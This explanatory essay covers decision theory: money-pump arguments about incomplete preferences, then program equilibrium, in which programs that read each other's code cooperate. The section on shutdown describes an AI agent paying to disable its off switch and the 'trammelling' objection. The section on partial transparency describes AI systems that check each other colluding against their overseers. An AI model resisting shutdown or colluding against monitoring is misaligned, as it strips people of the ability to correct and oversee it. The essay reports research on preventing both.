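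This stops the pump, but it makes the ranking of law and music depend on which of them has a worse version on the list. If A− is replaced with a slightly worse musical career, B−, the same count puts B first and A second. The argument about odds also assumes that each career has a utility the agent doesn't yet know, which means that the agent has a complete ranking but is unsure what it is. Raz's example was meant to describe someone who might know everything about both careers and still not prefer either.

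### Planning with incomplete preferences

When people cannot rank two options, they often keep what they have. *Choices without preferences* (2025), a paper in *Psychological Review*, uses this to explain the *endowment effect*, people's tendency to value something more once they own it. It treats keeping what one has as a sensible way to act on incomplete preferences, and proposes a separate "implementation theory" for how agents should act on them.

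Sticking with the current option prevents the loss in the career example. But suppose the person starts with A− and can swap it for B, and then B for A. If they refuse the first swap, they keep A− when they could have had A. The rule about options already turned down doesn't clearly help, because nobody has offered them A yet. To avoid missing out on A, they have to look ahead to the second swap.

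In the forum post *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, the philosopher Sami Petersen adapts Bradley's strong maximality to decisions made in stages by applying it to whole plans. At the start, the agent rules out any plan if it prefers the result of another available plan. Later it may take only actions that fit a remaining plan. In the career example, the possible results are A, B and A−. The agent rules out A− because A is available, and may plan for A or B. If it swaps A for B, it must then keep B. If it starts with A−, it must accept the first swap.

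Petersen distinguishes *forcing* money pumps, in which an agent's preferences require it to take a sure loss, from *non-forcing* ones, in which they only permit it to take the loss or miss a gain. The post aims to show that agents who follow the rule are safe from both.

An agent that follows this rule resembles the resolute agents who defend the Allais preferences, since both let earlier plans limit later choices. But a resolute agent may have to carry out a plan when it would now prefer something else. Petersen's agent keeps B when it does not prefer A−, which seems much easier to defend.

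### The two papers of October 2026

The special issue on dynamic choice ran papers for and against completeness back to back, according to EconPapers. The first was Petersen's "Dynamic choice without the completeness axiom". Its abstract, on the philosophy directory PhilPeople, starts from the game theorist Robert Aumann's claim that completeness neither describes people accurately nor has much appeal as a norm. Many people also think that rationality requires dynamic consistency, but the two views can conflict even if the agent's preferences never change. Someone can plan to swap A for B and keep it, then take A−, a slightly worse version of A, without ever choosing something they disprefer.

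Petersen assumes that an agent's preferences are transitive but may be incomplete, and identifies the most permissive preference-based rule that keeps the agent dynamically consistent. Permissiveness matters because an agent could always stay consistent by adopting an arbitrary complete ranking, but it would then forbid itself many harmless choices.

The second paper was Johan Gustafsson's "A behavioural money-pump argument for completeness". It continues the project of his book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), which defends all four axioms of expected utility theory. The argument for completeness needs none of the other axioms, but the argument for transitivity assumes completeness, and the argument for independence assumes both. If completeness fails, the money-pump case for the other axioms fails too.

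The basic pump against gaps has four premises:

- **Insensitivity.** If an agent has a gap between A and B, there is some slightly worse A− that also has a gap with B.
- **Permission.** When an agent has a gap between two options, it may choose either.
- **Separability.** What an agent may do at a choice point depends only on what is still ahead. This is Hammond's subtree consistency.
- **No sure loss.** Rationality never permits an agent that knows the whole decision tree to end up with something worse than it could have kept for free.

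Under the first three premises, the agent may trade A for B and then B for A−, but the fourth rules this out. Under Petersen's forum rule, whether the agent may take A− depends on whether it could have had A, so the rule violates separability. For the same reason, the rule limits the agent's permission to choose either of two options separated by a gap. Gustafsson defends separability, and the book has a chapter against resolute choice.

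Gustafsson's book defines a money-pump argument as one showing that the agent *would* end up paying for something it could have kept, so it is not enough to show that a loss is permitted. To build a pump that forces this loss on an agent with a preference gap, Gustafsson adds a principle of caution. Roughly, an agent should avoid moving on to a later choice that could leave it worse off and could not leave it better off. In the career example, moving on from A could lead to A− but not to anything better than A, so the agent should keep A.

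This principle is hard to accept. An agent that moves on can keep B, and nobody else will make that choice for it. It has a reason to be cautious only if it can't rely on itself to keep B, and Petersen's agent can rely on itself to do so. Caution therefore seems convincing only to someone who already accepts separability.

A behavioural argument is also difficult to make because gaps in an agent's ranking are hard to detect from its choices. The usual test is to add a small bonus to one option. Suppose an agent swaps A for B, then refuses to swap B for A plus a dollar. If it had been indifferent between A and B, it would have taken the dollar. So it either prefers B to A or has a gap, and a single pair of choices can't show which.

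### What Hammond's theorem shows about completeness

Hammond's 1988 argument also ends with a complete ranking, but much of the completeness comes from his definition of preference. An option counts as at least as good as another if Hammond's rule allows the agent to choose it when only those two are available. Since the rule must always allow at least one choice, every pair is ranked. If the agent may choose either option, they count as tied, whether the agent is indifferent or can't compare them.

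The definition alone doesn't rule out behaviour like that of the person choosing a career. Hammond's other assumptions do. Suppose the rule accepts either option from A and B, and either from B and A−, but only A from A and A−. Three trees with the same three options then lead to a contradiction:

1. The agent takes B or moves on to a choice between A and A−. It would never take A−. By consequentialism, A− is then unacceptable in every tree with these options.
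2. The agent keeps A or moves on to a choice between B and A−. By subtree consistency, both would be acceptable there. Since A− must not come out of the tree, the agent must not move on, so B is unacceptable too.
3. The agent takes A− or moves on to a choice between A and B. A− is unacceptable, so it moves on. By subtree consistency, B is now acceptable, which contradicts the second tree.

The solution is again to reject subtree consistency. An agent that has passed up A can refuse A− in the second tree, even though it would have accepted A− if B and A− had been its only options from the start.

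Someone can accept all of Hammond's assumptions without having complete preferences. A person who can't compare law with music might decide, to avoid trouble, always to act as if any legal career were better. Their behaviour would fit a complete ranking and satisfy the assumptions. But they don't think that law is better, and they wouldn't have objected to adopting the opposite policy.

Hammond's theorem shows that we can represent an agent's behaviour as satisfying completeness. In a comment on Grilo's summary of the theorem, Anthony DiGiovanni asked whether we should have complete preferences when we compare our options. The theorem doesn't settle that question, because it doesn't specify how an agent should rank two options that it can't compare.

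### Preferential gaps and the shutdown of AI systems

The usual conclusion of a money-pump argument is that rationality requires agents to satisfy an axiom. In AI safety, the conclusion is often that sufficiently advanced artificial agents *will* satisfy it. The philosopher Elliott Thornley criticises this use of money pumps in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), arguing that neither conclusion is a theorem. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows what follows if an agent satisfies the axioms, while a money-pump argument needs substantive assumptions that could be false.

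The money-pump argument for completeness, the requirement that an agent can rank every pair of options, makes the doubtful assumption that advanced agents won't follow a rule against taking anything worse than what they have turned down. Thornley sees good reasons for an agent that can't rank some pairs of options to follow this rule, since it protects the agent from loss and never makes it act against its preferences. An AI system clever enough to notice the money pump could presumably also notice the rule.

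Thornley wants to use gaps in an agent's preferences. An AI system with goals may resist shutdown, because it can usually achieve more if it keeps running. Suppose a robot collects coins and prefers ten coins with a late shutdown to five with an early one. It then has a reason to pay a coin to disable its off switch. Making it indifferent between the two outcomes wouldn't help for long, because adding one coin to either outcome would give it a preference again.

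Thornley proposes a robot that prefers more coins to fewer when the shutdown time is the same, but has a preferential gap between outcomes with different shutdown times. If this robot pays to disable the switch, it has one coin fewer no matter when shutdown comes, and gains only a better chance of a late shutdown, which it doesn't care about. The principle of Timestep Near-Dominance extends this to uncertain outcomes. Roughly, it requires that the agent not mind when probability shifts between shutdown times.

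Petersen's forum rule would let such an agent keep the gaps in its preferences without being open to money pumps. One reader objected that the agent would lose its gaps anyway, because it would pick a plan at the start and from then on act as if it had complete preferences that match the plan. If the plan involved blocking the off switch, the agent would block it. This worry is known as *trammelling*, in which repeated choices gradually lead an agent to behave as if its preferences were complete.

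A decision tree with a coin toss shows why this is a serious objection. On heads the agent chooses between A and B−, a slightly worse version of B. On tails it chooses between B and A−. The agent can't rank the options in either choice, so either option seems fine. But an agent that would take B− on heads and A− on tails could have had A on heads and B on tails, which is better overall. To avoid this, it has to coordinate the two choices, and every plan that does so fits some complete ranking. With thousands of such branches, the agent would have to trade law against music at something like a fixed rate.

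Petersen replied that a choice doesn't reveal a preference. An agent that picks B from a menu of A, B and A− may pick A the next time it sees the same menu, so anyone who had concluded that it preferred B would predict wrongly. Petersen uses "trammelling" to mean the shrinking of the set of permissible options, and argues that this doesn't happen under certainty or ordinary uncertainty. It can happen when the agent is unaware of some of its options, but only within limits. Thornley's proposal depends on what the agent regards as permissible before it chooses, because that determines whether it minds a shift in probability between shutdown times.

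The reader answered that safety depends on the agent's behaviour. We want a system that never spends resources to change whether someone presses the button, however we describe its preferences. The reader also pictured the agent as two subagents, one that cares about outcomes where the button is pressed and one that cares about the rest. They might agree to press the button in some situations and block it in others. Petersen doesn't think that a single agent with gaps in its preferences has to work this way, but agreed that such deals would be a major obstacle for anyone who built one out of subagents.

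Petersen seems to be right that following one plan doesn't make the agent's preferences complete. But a system that makes a single plan for its whole working life may never face the same set of options twice, so its operators would never observe whether its preferences were complete. Petersen also accepts that making several shutdown times permissible isn't enough, since the agent could still pick a plan that interferes with the shutdown button. Thornley's proposal therefore adds further conditions on how the agent chooses, and its safety depends on those conditions as well as on the gaps in the agent's preferences.

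## How programs that read each other's code can cooperate

An agent whose preferences satisfy every axiom can still do badly when the outcome also depends on someone else. The standard example is the *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, gave the game these payoffs in *Theory and Decision*, with the row player's first:

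| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. Two players who reason this way get 1 point each, although they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

In 1966 the game theorist Anatol Rapoport discussed an argument for cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma. If both players are perfectly rational and in the same position, they will reach the same decision, just as two good students get the same answer to a sum. They will then get either 2 each or 1 each, so each player should cooperate. But one player's decision doesn't cause the other's. Howard wanted to avoid the "murky waters" of free will and backwards causation, so he replaced the players with computer programs that receive each other's code before they act. He credited the underlying idea to the economist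 Ken Binmore, who had suggested studying players with their code numbers written on their foreheads.

### Howard's MIRROR program

Two programs that use the obvious strategy, simulating the opponent and then picking the best reply, never finish running against each other. The simulation also seems pointless, since defecting is the best reply to either move.

Howard's MIRROR program compares the opponent's code with its own, cooperating if they are identical and defecting otherwise, without predicting anything. This comparison requires the program's own text, but the program can't simply contain a complete copy of itself, because that copy would have to contain another copy, and so on. Howard solves this by writing the program in two parts, a set of instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. The instructions check that the opponent's text starts with the quoted words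 and then repeats them in quotation marks, a test that only an identical text passes. Howard's appendix implements this in 37 lines of BASIC.

He then imagined a tournament with five MIRROR programs and five that always defect. Each program plays every other program once, so it plays nine games:

- A MIRROR program earns 4 × 2 = 8 points against the other MIRROR programs and 5 × 1 = 5 against the defectors, a total of **13**.
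- A defector earns 1 point in every game, a total of **9**.

The defectors never get the 3 points for exploiting a cooperator, because MIRROR cooperates only with copies of itself. For the same reason, a few defectors could not take over a population of MIRROR programs.

As the paper went to press, Howard discovered that the economist R. Preston McAfee had reached the same result in an unpublished 1984 paper. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz rediscovered the program and in 2004 introduced the term *program equilibrium*. In a *program game*, each player submits a program that can read the other programs before it acts. The submitted programs are in equilibrium if no player gains by submitting a different one. Two copies of MIRROR are in equilibrium because a player who submits anything else faces defection and earns at most 1. Tennenholtz also showed that in other games, programs of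 this kind can sustain roughly every outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself.

Howard responded to the objection that two identical programs are really one player. He argued that a program could compare only the code that plays the prisoner's dilemma, so the two programs could differ in everything else. He also noted that two different programs could each recognise the other without recognising itself.

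A more serious problem is that MIRROR depends on the exact text. If one programmer types an extra space, the two programs no longer match, and both defect even though they work the same way. Howard saw this and compared it to groups of people who cooperate among themselves but not with outsiders who barely differ from them. Two people who write their programs separately would almost never produce the same text, so they would have to agree on the code beforehand.

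### Cooperating with a small probability

Oesterheld (2018) proposed a remedy in *Robust program equilibrium*, published in the same journal. The proposed program cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates how the opponent's program would play against it and copies the resulting action. An extra space in the opponent's code makes no difference, because the program responds only to the opponent's behaviour.

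When two such programs meet, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on. At every level there is a chance of ε that the program cooperates without running the other, which ends the chain. The probability that the chain continues past n levels is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the chain avoids the endless regress that Howard described. With ε = 0.1, the chain has ten levels on average and goes past fifty only about 0.5 percent of the time. The last program in the chain always cooperates, and every program above it copies the one it ran. Both players therefore cooperate with certainty, however small ε is.

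Could a player gain by submitting something else? Suppose the other program cooperates with probability p. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability

q = ε + (1 − ε)p.

With Howard's payoffs, a player earns 2 points if the opponent cooperates, plus 1 point if it defects itself. The other program's expected payoff is therefore

2q + (1 − p) = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

The opponent's expected payoff rises with p, its probability of cooperating, if the program's probability of cooperating outright, ε, is below 1/2. Always cooperating is then the opponent's best choice and earns it 2. With ε = 0.1, always defecting earns only 1.2. If ε is above 1/2, the program cooperates outright so often that defecting against it earns more than cooperating.

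Oesterheld's program loses some points in exchange for this protection. Against a defector, it earns 1 − ε, slightly less than MIRROR would. It also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, and so earns 2 points where defecting would earn 3. AXRP's podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026) covers, among other topics, how to avoid this.

Oesterheld's program resembles *tit for tat*, Rapoport's strategy for playing the prisoner's dilemma many times against the same opponent. Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. It did extremely well in the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held around 1980. Oesterheld's program copies the opponent's move in a simulation instead of a previous round, and with probability ε it skips the simulation and cooperates, as tit for tat does in the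 first round.

The same method works for other strategies and other two-player games. For a strategy that responds only to the opponent's last move, the program plays the strategy's opening move with probability ε. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program, treats the result as the last move and responds as the strategy would. For example, a forgiving version of tit for tat that overlooks one defection in ten becomes a program that cooperates a tenth of the time when the simulated opponent defects. Oesterheld proved that such programs inherit properties of the original strategies. Much of what game theorists know about repeated games can therefore help with games played only once.

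### Proving that the other program will cooperate

A program can also reason about its opponent without running it. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz and colleagues (2014) studied programs that look for mathematical proofs about each other. The simplest, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

It's natural to expect two FairBots to defect, since each seems to be waiting for the other. But they cooperate, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. The argument goes like this:

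1. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.
2. If P has a proof, each FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. The system can work this out from the two programs' code.
3. By Löb's theorem, P therefore has a proof.
4. The FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

No real program can search through infinitely many proofs, but Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that the result also holds for FairBots that search only proofs up to a large enough length.

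Unlike Oesterheld's program, FairBot never cooperates with a defector, because it cooperates only after proving that its opponent will. But Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that it may be difficult or impossible to prove things about an opponent that is a large neural network. Simulating such an opponent only requires being able to run it.

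*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) showed that players still cooperate when one chooses a program based on proofs and the other chooses one based on simulation. If FairBot, the proof-based program, cooperates, then Oesterheld's simulation-based program does too, either outright or by copying FairBot. So if FairBot could prove that Oesterheld's program cooperates, FairBot would cooperate, and that would make the statement true. By Löb's theorem, the proof exists, and FairBot finds it.

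PrudentBot, another program from the 2014 paper, avoids cooperating with unconditional cooperators by also requiring proof that its opponent would defect against a defector. Oesterheld's program fails this test because it cooperates with defectors with probability ε. Oesterheld's revised version of PrudentBot requires only that the opponent defect against a defector with some minimum probability, no more than 1 − ε. With this change, the simulating program and three types of proof-based program all cooperate with one another, and any pair of them is a program equilibrium. MIRROR still cooperates only with exact copies of itself.

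So two programmers don't need to agree on their code, or even on a general method, for their programs to cooperate. But both need to submit one of these conditional cooperators, because two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium.

### More than two players

With three players, a program that simulates its opponents runs two others, each of which may run two more, and so on. Each program simulates its opponents with probability 1 − ε, so it starts 2(1 − ε) new programs on average. If ε is below 1/2, this average is more than one, and the process may never end.

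If all the programs had access to the same random numbers, every branch could stop at the same level. Cooper and colleagues proved that, with this shared randomness, a generalised version of Oesterheld's program can achieve the range of outcomes that Tennenholtz had established for programs that compare text. Without shared randomness, their version still achieves more than Oesterheld's original, but they proved that no simulation-based programs can achieve Tennenholtz's full range. Although MIRROR is sensitive to a stray space, comparing texts requires no simulation and works for any number of players.

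### Language models that write the programs

For decades people wrote the programs in these games, mostly to prove theorems about them. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models could write the programs instead.

The researchers first checked whether models understand such code, using 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma from a public code library. Each model had to predict from a strategy's code whether the strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when the researchers had removed comments and replaced informative class names, and 84 percent of the time when they had scrambled every name in the code. Models made more mistakes on strategies that involve chance, as Oesterheld's program does.

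In the main experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. They did ten runs of ten stages each. At every stage, each agent wrote a Python program that played ten rounds of a game. Before writing its next program, the agent could see its opponent's previous one and the results so far. The games were the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid and can take coins that make the other player lose points.

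All three types of agent generally scored best against the cooperative agents, but exploitation was only moderate. To see which types would last, the researchers simulated populations in which types with above-average scores became more common. In the Coin Game, the pure score-maximisers took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive ones were both stable.

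The programs used their opponents' code most at the first stage, and this use then fell sharply. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents moved towards simple variants of tit for tat, which depend only on the opponent's earlier moves. Since each program played ten rounds, it could reward and punish its opponent without reading any code. The experiment shows that language models can understand and write strategic programs, but it provides less evidence about whether they would find something like Oesterheld's program in a single-round game, where reading the code is the only way to cooperate safely.

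### Partial transparency and collusion

All these results assume that each program sees the other's complete code. AI systems usually know much less about each other, perhaps only that they come from the same company. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) studied intermediate levels of knowledge in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*.

Cooperation between AI systems could be dangerous. Some safety methods have one system check another's work. Each system may have an incentive to report the other, although both would do better, by their own standards, if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation means colluding against the people in charge.

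In one model, each program assigns a probability to each of the eight programs it might be facing. It cooperates if the probability that its opponent is one it would cooperate with is high enough. The researchers varied how much the programs learned about each other, from nothing (0) to everything (1), and how high that probability had to be before they cooperated.

Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency increased. When programs required 80 percent confidence and learned about their opponents' behaviour, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium existed and every simulated population reached it. When programs required 50 percent confidence, the threshold was 0.14, or 0.07 if they learned about similarities in code instead. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency to cooperate.

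These thresholds depend on the eight programs and the payoffs, so a developer can't use them to decide how much two real systems may safely know about each other. The same paper proves a more general theorem that if both players can always change what their program does without changing what the other observes, program equilibria in which neither player randomises have the same outcomes as the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. Cooperation therefore depends on whether the information would reveal a betrayal. MIRROR reacts even to irrelevant changes, such as an extra space, while a program with poor information may miss a betrayal.

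Duclaux and colleagues also checked their results in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs, with AI agents writing most of the roughly 159,000 lines. They settled an open question about what happens when FairBot plays its opposite, a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in FairBot's code produces this second program. In their proof system the two actions are interchangeable labels, so every proof has a swapped version of the same length. The two programs' proof searches therefore either both succeed or both fail, and either way the programs take opposite actions. Since FairBot never cooperates with a defector, FairBot defects and its opposite cooperates.

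### Fast programs and Newcomb's problem

Howard also considered a game in which only one program can predict the other. A fast program always has time to simulate a slow one, and it plays whatever it predicts the slow one will play, a strategy Howard called TAT-FOR-TAT. The slow program gets 2 points if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so it should cooperate, even though defecting would earn more against any fixed move. Howard noted that the slow program faces *Newcomb's problem*.

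In Newcomb's problem, a very reliable predictor offers someone two boxes. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains $1 million if the predictor expected the person to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The person may take just the opaque box or both. *Evidential decision theory* evaluates an action by what one should expect to happen given that one takes it. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, taking one box is worth $990,000 on average and taking both is worth $11,000, so the theory recommends taking one. *Causal decision theory* evaluates an action only by what it causes. Since the choice can't change what is already in the opaque box, taking both always adds $1,000, and this theory recommends taking both.

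Some philosophers deny that the two theories disagree. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) explains their argument, the "tickle defence", with a similar problem about smoking. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a condition causes both an urge to smoke and an illness. Evidential theory seems to imply that people shouldn't smoke, because smoking is a sign of the condition. But a person who notices the urge, or "tickle", already has that evidence, and smoking adds nothing to it. The same reasoning leads to taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The philosopher Ellery Eells developed the idea in "Metatickles and the Dynamics of Deliberation", published in *Theory and Decision* in 1984.

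The tickle defence assumes that people can observe their own beliefs and desires well enough, and critics have used models of how people deliberate to argue that it fails. Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, replies that it works if we understand rational deliberation adequately. The journal published another paper on the subject, *Tickles, iteration, and habits* by Easwaran, Levinstein and Shear, in March 2026. Levinstein and Yoaav Isaacs had already argued in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (2024) that evidential theory is flawed but that Newcomb's problem is the wrong case to use against it. They point out that some of its rivals also recommend taking one box.

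The programmer who writes the slow program can avoid this dispute. The fast program predicts by running the submitted code, so submitting a program that cooperates causes the fast program to cooperate too. Causal and evidential theory therefore recommend the same choice to the programmer. They can differ only about a choice made after the prediction, and by then the code has settled what the slow program will do.
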